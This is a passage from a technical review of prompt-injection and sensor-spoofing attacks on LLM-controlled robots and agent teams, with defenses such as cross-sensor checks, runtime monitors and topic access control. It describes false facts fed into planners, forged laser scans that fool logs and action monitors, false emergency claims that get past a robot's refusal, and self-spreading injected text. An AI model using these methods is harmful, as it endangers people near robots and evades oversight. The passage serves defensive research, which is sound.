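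With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the planner, false facts produced the attacker's plan in 99% of cases on average and commands in 80%. Only 46% and 35% ended with the attacker's goal achieved in the simulator, since many plans failed on unreachable objects or missing steps. In the household simulator AI2-THOR, the response to commands differed sharply between planners:

| Planner in AI2-THOR | Command: planned, carried out | False facts: planned, carried out |
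|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88%, 38% | 100%, 48% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7%, 7% | 48%, 34% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 6%, 5% | 100%, 50% |

So a planner that nearly always ignores an injected command may still act on a false fact. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers fitted the false facts carefully to the scene and left the commands plain. DeepSeek adopted the attacker's plan 100% of the time when the false facts were fitted this way, but only 12.5% of the time when the false content didn't match the type of field it was in, and 37.5% when the altered entries didn't agree with each other. An attacker who controls only one of several sources would probably struggle to keep the false information consistent.

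These rates assume that the attacker can already alter the description. In one demonstration, a real humanoid robot left its route and headed for a computer, but the researchers had written the description by hand because the planner received no camera images.

### Forged distances

Dorzhiev tested putting a false fact into the prompt by forging the laser readings used to describe his simulated robot's surroundings in eight directions. His program published forged scans on the robot's internal message bus ten times a second, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the robot's next movement.

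| Forged scan | Movement chosen |
|---|---|
| 3.5 m clear all round (baseline) | Forward, 30 of 30 runs |
| Obstacle at 0.3 m in front, the rest clear | Left turn, 30 of 30 |
| Obstacles at 0.3 m all round | Stop, 30 of 30 |
| Front clear, obstacles at 0.3 m in the other seven directions | Stop, 30 of 30 |

The forged obstacles changed the robot's action in all 90 attack runs, but, as in Dorzhiev's label tests, these were three cases repeated many times, here on one model. In the first two, the model's answer was right for the readings it got. In the third, the robot stopped although the way ahead was open. Dorzhiev calls this a threshold effect, but he tried only one such pattern, so the experiment can't show how many blocked directions make the robot stop. The experiment also had no live sensor feed, so the model never received genuine readings alongside the forged ones.

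Dorzhiev acknowledges that anyone who can publish scans on this unprotected bus can also publish motor commands and take over the robot directly. Signing and access control on the bus would block both. He also expected a result of 100%, because nothing in the controller compares one sensor with another or a reading with the previous one. The model received only the current description, so the test can't show whether a model would notice a contradiction if it had the evidence.

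The test does show that a log or an action monitor may reveal little about a forged scan. The log records an obstacle and then a stop, which looks like a sound decision. A monitor will allow the motor command if it only checks that the planner chose it, or if it checks the command against the same forged scan. To find the forgery later, an investigator would need the raw readings from other sensors and a record of which program published each scan.

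All three forged scans added obstacles. Dorzhiev didn't test the more dangerous case, a forged scan that shows an open path where a person is standing.

### Warnings that might be true

People need to be able to warn a robot, so false warnings are harder to block than false distance readings. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested whether short, plausible warnings could make a household robot stop for no reason. Eight of their 15 phrases told the robot to stop, and the other seven reported a hazard such as smoke or an overheating motor. The stop phrases are orders rather than warnings, but any bystander may reasonably give them.

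The robot was simulated. At each decision, a vision-language model received a generated picture of a room, a household task and an audio transcript with the warning in it, and picked one of 25 actions. Steinberg and Gal argue that a cheap loudspeaker behind a shelf could deliver the same words, but their tests used no sound. They ran four models with seven system prompts, which they count as seven defences, although one is simply the ordinary prompt that trusts audio. These are the results for the five most effective phrases:

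| Instruction in the system prompt | False stops, average of four models | False stops, range | Any disruption, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, audio trusted | 68% | 45–84% | 45–96% |
| Obey only the registered voice | 58% | 39–94% | 44–100% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 31% | 10–71% | 11–86% |
| Slow down and ask the operator | 24% | 8–45% | 25–100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 12–34% | 14–100% |
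| Ignore warnings in the audio | 12% | 2–30% | 5–98% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9% | 0–30% | 5–87% |

"Any disruption" also includes calling a person over and just acknowledging the warning. When told to ignore audio, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of trials but spent its turn acknowledging the warning in another 88%. The combined 98% overstates the attack's effect, because about two thirds of Qwen's trials with this prompt counted as disrupted even without a warning, according to Steinberg and Gal's subtraction. A single acknowledgement also uses only one step and doesn't necessarily lead to a stall.

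More seriously, when told to ignore audio, all four models responded to real hazards less than 7% of the time, and GPT-5-Nano responded 0.6% of the time. A false warning can have the same wording as a true one, so a rule based only on wording has to treat them alike. Waiting for three warnings has a similar weakness, because a person whose hand is caught in the robot arm may shout only once, and a loudspeaker can easily play three warnings. Steinberg and Gal conclude that every prompt that reduced false stops also reduced the response to real hazards, but they give detailed hazard figures only for the prompt to ignore audio, so the general claim has less evidence behind it.

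The registered-voice rule did badly because a transcript doesn't contain the speaker's voice. The camera rule helped three models but raised InternVL3.5's false stops from 45% to 71%. Asking a model to compare two sources evidently doesn't have the same effect as having software compare them.

Different warnings were more persuasive than one warning repeated. GPT-5-Nano stopped in 65% of trials after one warning, 69% after the same warning twice, and 97% after two different ones. For Qwen the figures were 70%, 46% and 90%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as coming from independent sources, though both may come from the same loudspeaker. They report an advantage over repetition of two to eight times, but in their main comparison it never exceeds 2.7 times.

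With audio trusted, Qwen's rate of false stops also rose from 28% for single decisions to 87% on the turns with a warning in four-turn conversations. Safety training doesn't seem to be the main cause of false stops, at least in Qwen. A version with its safety training largely removed stopped 14.5% of the time over all phrases and prompts, compared with 13.8% for the original.

The operator's orders reached the model differently in each of the three deployment modes: in an audio stream shared with everyone else's speech, in a shared stream with speaker labels, or separately as text. Across all phrases and prompts, the false-stop rate was 2–4% with separate text and 5–14% in the two audio modes. The separate route for the operator's orders is the more likely explanation for this difference. Steinberg and Gal instead think models give extra weight to text marked as audio, but they describe the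 warning as carrying that mark in all three modes.

Better evidence could help the robot avoid this trade-off. A report of an overheating motor stopped the robot in 11% of trials and a report of a spill in 2%, probably because the model could check the picture for a spill but had no motor temperature reading. A real robot can have a temperature sensor in its motor. In the packing cell, software could stop the arm at any shouted warning, read the relevant instruments, look for people nearby, and call the operator if it still can't tell whether the warning is true. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying the speaker's voice before transcription, using a separate classifier and adding hardware interlocks, but they tested none of these. Voice verification would also block warnings from a visitor who has seen something the staff have missed.

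### Attacks on the signal itself

A false reading can also change how a robot moves without being turned into text. Policies take camera images directly, so an attacker who disturbs the image can mislead the policy while the planner's instruction stays correct. Lu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Phantom Menace* with six attacks on cameras, using lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound, and two on microphones. They simulated all eight, then tried them on a real robot arm.

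In the simulator, the damage depended heavily on the policy. OpenVLA completed between 54% and 88% of tasks without an attack, but a strong laser cut this to zero on all four task sets. π0, a newer policy, still completed between 24% and 78%. On the real arm, almost every camera attack left every policy with at most one success in ten trials. The main exceptions were attacks that put coloured stripes in the image. π0 succeeded six times when interference caused the stripes and three times when a laser did. The arm also dropped objects and hit things.

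In simulation, π0 still succeeded at least 92% of the time on three of the four task sets under projected light, even at full strength, but on the real arm it succeeded only once in ten attempts. Lu and colleagues nonetheless describe the real results as closely matching the simulation. The gap gives builders reason to be wary of simulated robustness to this attack.

The microphone attacks differ because speech recognition turns the sound into a text instruction. When noise drowned out the instruction, π0 fell from ten successes to none. When the attack added a spoken order not to move, π0 still succeeded nine times, but OpenVLA-OFT, which follows language more closely, fell from eight successes to none.

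Training on disturbed images raised OpenVLA's success under medium ultrasound blur from almost nothing to 57% and 67% on two task sets, but lowered its success on clean images by about three points. Lu and colleagues trained and tested on the same six kinds of camera attack, and only in simulation, so the gain may not carry over to a new kind of attack.

### Checks on sensor data

**Agreement between independent sensors.** Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, tested a check for robots that locate themselves by matching successive laser scans. An outside laser can insert false points and shift the estimated position. Wheel odometry, which estimates movement from the turning of the wheels, and inertial sensors don't look at the surroundings, so the laser can't affect them. The check computes

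D = w₁ × (error in direction) + w₂ × (error in speed),

where each error is the difference between the movement according to the scans and the movement according to the wheels and inertial sensors. When D passes a threshold, the robot discards the laser position and continues by dead reckoning, which means adding up its own measured movements. After the attack it restarts the laser matching.

In simulation, the detector caught 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were real attacks. The 96% depends on how common attacks were in the test, so a larger share of alarms would likely be false in a warehouse where attacks are rare. Nagata and colleagues also say the weights are hard to set for an unknown route. Their real-world experiment tested only the attack, which worked nearly every time.

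Combining sensors protects against false readings only if software also compares them. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes several attacks in which a false laser reading reaches the planner because the laser dominates the combined estimate.

**Plausibility over time.** Software can compare each reading with the previous one and with the distance the robot has travelled, since objects don't jump from place to place and the view should change as the robot moves. A sudden change may still be real, for instance when a box falls off a shelf, so a reading that fails this check justifies looking again but not driving on.

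**Age limits.** Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation system for ROS 2, has a component that stops the robot when sensor readings stop arriving. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* page gives a default limit of two seconds, in which a cart moving at 0.5 m/s covers a metre. The page's example settings allow the laser scanner only 0.2 seconds, or 10 cm of travel. An age limit catches a dead sensor or a blocked connection, but Dorzhiev's forged scans would pass because they arrive ten times a second and are always fresh. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malware inside laser scanners, reports the same gap in systems that stopped when the scanner stopped sending data but passed on false shapes. It ranks signed firmware and checks of the scanner's own software above comparison with other sensors.

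**Obstacle avoidance outside the language model.** Nav2's *Collision Monitor* describes this component as a filter on speed commands that slows or stops the robot when enough obstacle points fall inside a zone around it. It processes a 360-point scan in about five milliseconds, and text in the planner's context cannot prevent it from stopping the robot. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the general method, runtime shielding, in which a separate mechanism checks each action before the robot performs it, regardless of how the robot's main controller was trained.

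The monitor also needs accurate sensor data. Nav2's example reads laser scans from the same topic where Dorzhiev forged messages, so a forged scan that hides a person would mislead both the planner and the monitor. Dorzhiev's controller also sends speed commands straight to the topic where the monitor normally publishes its output, so those commands would bypass the monitor. Nav2 warns that the monitor isn't a certified safety device.

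### A cart with three conflicting sensors

Suppose the cart is driving to the packing cell at 0.5 m/s with a camera, wheel odometry and a range sensor that reports ten times a second.

| Moment | Range sensor, straight ahead | Camera | Wheel odometry | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.5 m | Clear floor | Moving at 0.5 m/s | Drive |
| 0.1 seconds later | 0.3 m | Clear floor | 5 cm further forward | Stop |
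| After backing up slowly | 0.3 m | Clear floor | 20 cm back | Stay, report the range sensor |

The range dropped by 3.2 m while the cart moved 5 cm. For the reading to be correct, something would have had to approach at about 32 m/s or appear from the side. The second is possible, so the cart stops even though the camera shows clear floor. It then backs up over floor it has just crossed. A real, stationary obstacle should now be about half a metre away, but the reading hasn't changed. Wheel odometry therefore helps expose the faulty reading, even though it can't detect obstacles. Dirt on the sensor would produce the same pattern as a crude forgery, and in either case somebody should inspect the sensor before the cart relies on it again.

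If a normal trip takes two minutes and this test takes 40 seconds, an attacker who triggers the test on every trip cuts the cart's output by a quarter. If a person has to come over each time, delaying the cart by five minutes, output falls by about 70%.

Letting the camera overrule the range sensor would avoid these stops, but then an attacker would only have to deceive the camera to hide an obstacle. Suppose each sensor misses an obstacle 1% of the time and reports a false one 1% of the time, independently of the other. If either sensor can stop the cart, the cart misses an obstacle only once in 10,000 cases, while false stops rise from 1% to about 2%. That is usually a good tradeoff for a cart that operates among people.

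The calculation fails when the sensors share a cause of error. On a wet, polished floor, the wheels can slip while reflections confuse both the camera and the range sensor. An attacker with write access to the message bus can forge all three streams and make them agree. Even when all the sensors are right, the program that summarises their readings for the planner can be compromised, and Liu, Wang and colleagues inserted their false facts at that stage. The comparison should therefore use the raw readings, before they are converted to text. At least one way of stopping the robot, such as a contact bumper wired directly to the motor controller, should not depend on the bus.

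## How injected text spreads from one robot to another

A robot can act on a hostile sign that it never saw, because its teammates' text may end up in its own context. There are three main paths:

- one planner controls the whole team and reads every robot's observations in a single prompt;
- each robot has its own planner, and the robots send each other messages in natural language;
- several planners read and write a common memory or task list.

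Many systems combine these paths. The cart and the arm in the packing cell exchange messages, but they would probably also share a list of open orders. Blocking injected text on one path would not stop it from spreading through the other.

### One prompt for the whole team

Nagaraja and colleagues tested the shared prompt in the same simulated kitchen as their single-robot experiments. The task was again to put food in the fridge, and the injected text was the false contamination notice about the mug and the egg. The LLaMAR framework now controlled two or three robots, called Alice, Bob and Charlie. At each step, one model call received all the robots' observations, in that order, and returned an action for each robot.

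In the main tests, only one robot's observations contained the notice. A teammate counted as affected if it carried out at least one injected action during the run.

| Team | Robot that saw the notice | Teammates affected |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots | Alice | Bob in 5 of 5 runs |
| Two robots | Bob | Alice in 0 of 5 |
| Three robots | Alice | Bob in 3 of 5, Charlie in 3 of 5 |
| Three robots | Charlie | Alice in 0 of 5, Bob in 0 of 5 |

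In the two-robot team, when Alice saw the notice, the planner gave most of the breaking to Bob. Bob averaged 2.0 injected actions per run and Alice 0.6, while Alice kept carrying food. When Bob saw the notice, he averaged 6.6 injected actions and Alice none. The team broke 80% of the target objects in both cases, but put away 87% of the food when Alice saw the notice and only 47% when Bob did.

Because of this delegation, an investigator who reviews only the robots' actions would suspect Bob, whose own observations contained no injected text. Investigators can find the cause only if the log records which robot's observations brought the text into the prompt.

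Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to the order of the prompt. They say the model has already read Alice's notice when it picks Bob's action, but has already picked Alice's action when it gets to Bob's notice. The second claim can't be right, because a language model receives the whole prompt, including Bob's notice, before it writes any of its answer.

Another explanation that fits the results at least as well is that the planner tends to keep Alice on the main task and give any extra work to a later robot, wherever the notice appears. When both robots saw the notice, Bob still averaged 7.2 injected actions and Alice 2.4. The order of the robots in the prompt may cause this tendency, but the experiments never changed it, so its effect can't be separated from that of the robots' names or their positions in the kitchen. Repeating the tests with Bob listed first would help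 separate them. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend putting robots that read untrusted text last in the prompt. This is easy to do, but the evidence is too weak to rely on it as a defence.

### What five runs can show

If the true rate of an effect is p, the chance of seeing it in all of five runs is p⁵. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the lower bound is the p for which p⁵ = 0.025, or about 48%. By the same calculation, the upper bound for an effect seen in none of five runs is about 52%. A result of "every run" or "never" in five runs is therefore compatible with a true rate close to one half.

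The difference between the two results is stronger evidence than either result alone. If a notice were equally likely to affect the teammate whichever robot saw it, a 5 to 0 split in either direction would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. So the difference between Alice and Bob is probably real for this model, kitchen and notice, but its size is very uncertain.

The three-robot results are weaker. The interval for 3 of 5 runs from 15% to 95%, and a split of 3 to 0 would arise by chance about one time in six. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that a larger team dilutes the effect, because Bob's rate fell from 100% with two robots to 60% with three. But Bob's rate was also 60% when they later repeated the two-robot test with Alice's notice. The two-robot batches together give 8 of 10, with an interval from 44% to 97%, so there is no good evidence of dilution.

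A builder would need 72 runs with no affected teammates to show, by the same method, that a design keeps the rate below 5%.

### A separate call for each robot

Nagaraja and colleagues then gave each robot its own call for choosing actions that contained only that robot's observations and state. The modules that made subtasks and checked progress still worked for the whole team, and the robots still shared the task description, subtask list and memory.

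When the notice was in Alice's observations, Bob performed an injected action in 3 of 5 runs with the shared call and in 0 of 5 with separate calls. In a three-robot team with separate calls, neither Bob nor Charlie performed an injected action. The drop from 3 to 0 could be chance on its own, but when the earlier batch of shared-call runs is included, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 0.7% of the time. The drop also has an obvious explanation, because separate calls kept the notice out of the prompt that chose Bob's action.

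Separate calls didn't protect Alice from injected text in her own observations. Her injected actions rose from 0.8 to 4.4 per run because the planner could no longer pass the work to Bob. The team still broke half of the target objects, down from 90%. When both robots saw the notice, Bob acted on it in all five runs.

The shared task list also remained open to injected text. In three of the five runs with only Alice exposed, the subtask module read her notice and added jobs that involved breaking things to the list Bob received. Bob ignored them and followed the original task, which was still in his prompt. Nagaraja and colleagues tried twelve more texts to get around this, some aimed at the subtask list and others at the shared memory. Eleven were run once each, and none of those got Bob to break anything. However, the upper confidence bound on a text's success rate after one failed run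 is 97.5%, so each result is weak evidence about that text.

The twelfth text presented the injected action as a way to protect the food that Bob was carrying. It entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four. In one run, it led him to break the egg, 13 steps after the food was in the fridge. In the other runs where his reasons mentioned contamination, his actions were correct but his reasons were wrong, which a monitor that checks only actions would miss.

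Bob acted on the text only when he had nothing left to do, so Nagaraja and colleagues suggest ending each episode as soon as the task is complete. A warehouse robot can't shut down after every order, but software can block any movement that isn't part of an open order. The robot would then wait at its dock between orders, regardless of what was in its memory.

Giving every robot its own memory would close this path more fully, but the study didn't test this. Bob would also no longer be able to learn from Alice that the fridge door is open or that the lettuce is already inside. With three robots, using separate calls raises LLaMAR's model calls per step from three to five, and each robot's call lacks its teammates' current view. The study has no attack-free runs with separate calls, so it can't show how much ordinary teamwork suffers.

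### Compromise through a single robot

When each robot has its own planner, injected text has to spread through the messages robots send each other. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, IJCAI 2026) tests how far an attacker can get by talking to just one robot, with no access to the model's weights, the software or the other robots.

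The attack framework, called InfectBot, separates spreading from acting. The attacker first persuades the entry robot to accept a set of instructions and pass it on, and the robots relay it until the others have adopted it. The attack then triggers the unsafe actions in stages. In both phases it can retry a robot that didn't respond. Huang and colleagues ran it in three simulated scenarios:

- in a warehouse patrol, each robot has to stay in its assigned zone, and the attack makes robots cross the boundaries;
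- in a hospital, the attack sends robots into private areas and makes them switch on their cameras;
- in a formation escort, robots guard a teammate with hazardous cargo, and the attack breaks up the formation or makes the carrier handle the cargo dangerously.

The two main scores need some care. Obedience covers only the entry robot:

obedience = accepted inputs that the robot then carried out ÷ all inputs that it accepted.

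An attacker who sends ten inputs, gets two accepted and sees both carried out would score 1.00, despite eight refusals. Infectiousness covers the other robots. Each robot gets points for the stages of the violation it reached, and more points if the influence came through several robots than if it came directly from the entry robot. Huang and colleagues divide each robot's points by the total weight of the stages it could have reached, then average over the robots. An infectiousness of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean 90% of the robots misbehaved.

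| Model | Warehouse: obedience, infectiousness | Hospital: obedience, infectiousness | Escort: obedience, infectiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.72, 0.69 | 0.73, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.64 | 0.90, 0.71 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.69, 0.52 | 0.97, 0.52 | 1.00, 0.63 |

Newer models didn't stop the spread. In the warehouse, GPT-5.1 scored 0.77 for obedience and 0.62 for infectiousness. Yet both GPT-5.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had perfect security scores when the researchers tested their system prompts with direct hostile requests. A robot's refusal of a stranger's request is evidently a poor guide to what it will do when a teammate passes the request on.

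Across the experiments, Huang and colleagues counted 832 unsafe events. The entry robot triggered 38.5% of them directly, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered 61.5%. About one event in ten came after five or more hops. Relaying therefore mattered, but a single badly affected run can contribute many events, so these counts don't give the probability that an attack will spread.

The attack was fastest with Kimi K2 in the escort, where it needed an average of three rounds to compromise every robot. Its "stealthiness" score there was 0.81, which means that 81% of the messages the robots received came from each other rather than from the attacker. The score rises when the robots talk more, and an operator who reads their messages might well notice the attack despite a high score.

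Huang and colleagues also say that the risk grows when robots have to resolve conflicts, such as two safety rules that contradict each other in an emergency. In their illustration, the entry robot first refuses an unsafe instruction, and the attacker then claims that an emergency requires setting the normal limits aside. If the team has agreed to let urgent safety messages override routine rules, a false emergency gets the same priority as a real one. This is plausible, especially given how readily false warnings stopped the household robot in Steinberg and Gal's tests. But Huang and colleagues didn't compare teams with and without such conflicts, so they didn't measure how much the conflicts add to the risk.

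### Earlier and later results in software agents

The idea of text that spreads from model to model predates these robot studies. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested it in chains of software agents, where the first agent reads an email, PDF or web page and the others refine its output. The hostile document contains instructions to perform a task and copy the whole text into the output, so the next agent receives the same instructions. For comparison, Lee and Tiwari also used a text with instructions for the first agent to pass on an order, but no instructions for further copying.

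When all agents could read the full message history, copying the injected text from agent to agent raised the success rate for scams, malware links and manipulated content by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5. Copying made data theft slightly less successful in longer chains of agents, probably because the agents had to copy the text accurately while also doing a complicated job. When agents saw only part of the history, the copying attack was about 20% less successful, but without copying, the attack rarely got past the second agent.

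Among failed attacks that relied on copying the injected text, the stronger model, GPT-4o, had ignored the text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the instructions or did nothing useful, which alone could break the chain. However, a planner that copies and follows text more reliably will also relay an attack more reliably if it accepts the injected text.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town whose agents met in random pairs. Starting from one agent, the infection reached everyone in a town of ten within 4.7 turns on average, and everyone in a town of fifty within about 11. If every agent has one partner per turn, the number infected can at most double each turn, so ten agents need at least four turns and this spread was nearly as fast as possible. However, the agents recalled only a few stored items at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated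 them. The infection died out after about three turns unless the injected text also persuaded that model to rate it highly. Importance ratings for a robot's saved notes should therefore come from software or the operator, not from a model that reads the notes.

*Prompt Infection* did not establish whether this would work outside a few handmade scenarios. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) lists that as a limitation, along with the lack of persistence between sessions. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed both with an attack on OpenClaw, a widely used framework for personal software agents. The attack survived restarts by writing itself into an agent's configuration. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models and spread over up to five hops, though the text tended to degrade as models rephrased it. The framework's own sandbox, which isolates an agent from files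 and tools, stopped the attack completely, but almost no public installations had it switched on.

Spread was more limited in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which put six software agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief and a drive to spread it by message. An agent counted as infected if its final memory file clearly promoted the belief. Concern for whale welfare spread fairly easily. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the system prompt stopped nearly all infections.

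These results are encouraging, but they don't transfer directly to robots. An order to go to another dock resembles whale welfare or ordinary work more than it resembles a harmful ideology. A planner can also follow a warning against strange beliefs more easily than a warning against messages falsely presented as teamwork, because a robot has to act on most of what its teammates send.

Spread was also much weaker when the first agent could reach only one teammate and needed that teammate to pass the idea on. A text that gets through each hop 60% of the time survives three hops in about 22% of attempts. But a long chain may not be enough, because if the attacker can try each hop three times, independently, the survival rate rises to about 82%. Limiting repeated messages therefore matters as much as having a long chain. The packing cell has only one hop between the cart and the arm, so distance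 doesn't protect it.

### Containing the spread

*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up the single-robot study by comparing team designs. In one, a central planner proposes a starting plan and the robots work out the details together. In another, the robots can't message each other, and a central planner collects their feedback and revises everyone's assignments. Both designs ran on the same two simulated tasks: a patrol with ground robots and drones, and a handover in which robots match items to suitable carriers.

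Each entry in the table is the range of unsafe-action scores across GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3. A score of 1 means roughly that every unsafe action the task defines took place, and the score gives more weight to actions several hops away. All the prompts included safety rules.

| Task and attacker | Central plan, then robots talk | Robots report only to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol, attacker talks to one robot | 0.69–0.98 | 0.07–0.20 |
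| Patrol, attacker controls one robot | 0.00–0.75 | 0.07–0.58 |
| Handover, attacker talks to one robot | 0.17–0.45 | 0.02–0.38 |
| Handover, attacker controls one robot | 0.04–0.90 | 0.18–0.42 |

In the patrol, removing direct messages helped a great deal against an outsider, but it helped less consistently elsewhere. The study reports that teams with no central planner did worst, but it tested those teams on three different tasks, so the lack of a planner may not be the reason.

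A central planner reads every robot's feedback together, which brings back the weakness of the shared prompt in the kitchen. The robots also can no longer sort out small problems on the spot, and the whole team may have to wait if the planner is slow or the connection fails. This is tolerable for a patrol that changes its route every few minutes. It would suit the packing cell less well, because the arm, while holding a fitting, may need the cart to shift the tray by a centimetre.

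Huang and colleagues also tried keeping the messages and checking their claims. A program compares each claim with available evidence, such as an inspection record, and adds a warning to any claim it can't verify. An unverified "zone clear" then reaches the receiving planner marked as a teammate's unconfirmed report. The share of cases with a violation fell from 70.0% to 36.6%, averaged over six combinations of design and attacker. It fell least, from 67% to 54%, for the patrol with direct messages and an attacker in control of one robot. The test used only Qwen3, with three runs per setting.

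More than a third of the cases still ended in a violation, which isn't surprising for a defence that is only text. Lee and Tiwari had a similar result with a simpler label that named the agent that wrote each message. The label alone lowered the attack's success by only 5%. Adding an instruction never to modify the user's request brought success down to 3%, but only against handmade attacks. Software could provide a firmer check by keeping the arm still until a sensor at the fixture detects the bin, whatever the cart has reported.

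Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, combined several controls at the boundaries between six software agents, including checking where messages came from, cleaning inputs and outputs, and narrowing each agent's tool access. Injection success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. They conclude that every known approach gives up some trustworthiness, usefulness or speed. Robot teams can tolerate less delay than office assistants, since a message about a moving load can be out of date within a second.

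Fixed message formats would limit the copying of injected text more directly, although none of these studies tested them on robots. The cart could report an order number, a bin number and a time, and choose from a short list of requests such as "hold the tray". Software on the arm would reject anything else. The cart could then no longer pass on a sentence from a bin label, but the label could still cause it to send the wrong bin number or make a permitted request at the wrong moment.

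The drawback is that the cart can't send the arm a message about anything the designers didn't foresee, such as a loose strap caught under the tray. It could instead send the arm "problem, please wait" and show the full description on the operator's screen. The arm has to wait, but a person reads the free text before it can affect a second robot.

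## Authenticating and restricting messages between robots

In the experiments on spread, the hostile text usually reached a robot from a real teammate, so proof of identity alone wouldn't have stopped it. Identity still matters, because without it any device on the network can give the arm orders. Suppose the cart has brought a bin to the packing cell and asks the arm to hold the tray steady. Before the arm moves, its software can put the request through four checks:

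- a sender check, to establish that the message came from the cart;
- a topic check, to establish that the cart may publish on the arm's command topic (a topic is a named stream of messages);
- a value check, to test each field of the command, such as how long the arm should hold the tray;
- a text check, to decide whether free text in the request may instruct the arm's planner.

| Message | Check that stops it |
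|---|---|
| A command from an unknown device | Sender |
| A command to the arm from a shelf camera with a valid certificate | Topic |
| A request from the cart to hold the tray for ten hours | Value |
| An old request, repeated by a robot that may use the topic | Value, if it covers the time and message number |
| A sentence from a bin label that the cart passes on as a request | Text |
| A report with the wrong bin number, because somebody swapped two labels | None |

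A cart that repeats a hostile label still passes the sender and topic checks. Its certificate shows that it holds a secret key, and the access list allows it to send requests to the arm. Neither check depends on what the cart's planner has read.

### Certificates and sender names

The Strands mesh runs on Zenoh, a protocol for exchanging messages between devices, and uses mutual TLS unless the builder switches it off. When two robots connect, each presents a certificate from the fleet's certificate authority and proves that it holds the matching secret key. A device that can't do this can't connect, so it can't send commands.

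TLS covers one connection at a time. If a router carries messages between the cart and the arm, the arm's connection is with the router, so the arm relies on the router to check the cart. If the cart also signs each message, the arm can verify the sender no matter how many routers are between them.

The example scripts for Strands run without any of this protection. Strands Labs require two settings to turn authentication off, so that nobody disables it with a single variable, but their developer preset is a single variable that applies both settings. A robot set up from an example script may therefore accept commands from any device on the same network.

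Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, tested what happens when a message's own sender field is the only evidence of its origin. Three language-model agents ran a home-automation system with lights, switches and sensors. They coordinated over MQTT, a lightweight protocol in which devices publish messages to a central broker, which delivers them to subscribers. The network was encrypted and closed to the public internet. In 100 ordinary commands, every message had a complete record of its sender, time and purpose. But the broker also accepted all four kinds of bad message that the researchers tried:

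- a command with no sender;
- a command in another agent's name;
- an old command sent again;
- a command published directly to a safety topic, bypassing the agents.

The complete records from honest agents were therefore no evidence that the system could catch a dishonest one.

In 150 trials that switched a light, a command took an average of 117 ms from publication to a confirmed change in the device. Zhan and colleagues conclude that an automatic monitor could intercept a bad command to a door lock, which takes about 500 ms to turn. But the monitor would also have to send its own command. If that takes another 117 ms and the monitor decides instantly, a cart moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 12 cm in the combined 234 ms before it begins to react.

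The forged messages had an unplanned side effect. The agent in charge of the others began to treat all MQTT traffic as hostile and refused genuine orders from its operator until a person confirmed them over the messaging service Telegram. This is one observation on one system, but the cause is clear. The agent had to read the forged messages to judge them, and after that it distrusted the whole channel. If software checks signatures and discards forgeries first, they never enter the agent's context.

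Zhan and colleagues recommend signing keys for each agent, protection against repeated messages, and access control by topic, but didn't test any of these. They also argue that a system's architecture determines its security more than any defence in the model or prompt. Their study excluded prompt injection, so it can't support that comparison.

### A valid certificate with too much reach

Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, describes a case where servers authenticated a client but did not restrict which topics it could read. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, extracted the token that proved he owned his DJI Romo vacuum so that he could steer it with a game controller. DJI's servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could view live camera feeds, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers'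 homes. DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to an MQTT broker with no access control by topic, which let any authenticated client subscribe to everything at once. Azdoufal used his own valid token, although Zhan and colleagues cite the case as an example of compromised credentials.

The Strands mesh has the same weakness until the builder supplies their own access list. The built-in list lets any robot with a certificate from the fleet's authority publish and subscribe on every topic. The software logs a warning about this whenever a session opens. One setting silences the warning without restricting access.

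Strands Labs are most concerned about routers that connect robots over the internet. With the default list on such a router, a thief with one robot's certificate could read every robot's status and camera images and send commands to the whole fleet. A strict list ties each certificate to particular topics, and Strands Labs recommend installing it on every internet-facing router as well as on the robots. For the packing cell, it could look like this:

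| Certificate | May publish on | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | Its own status, the arm's commands | Its own commands, the arm's status |
| Arm | Its own status, the cart's commands | Its own commands, the cart's status |
| Shelf camera | Its own images | Nothing |
| Operator's station | Both robots' commands | All status and images |

In a fleet of 200 robots that work in pairs, a stolen cart certificate would then let a thief command one arm instead of the whole fleet. The thief could still send that arm any message the cart is allowed to send, so the operator also needs a quick way to revoke the certificate.

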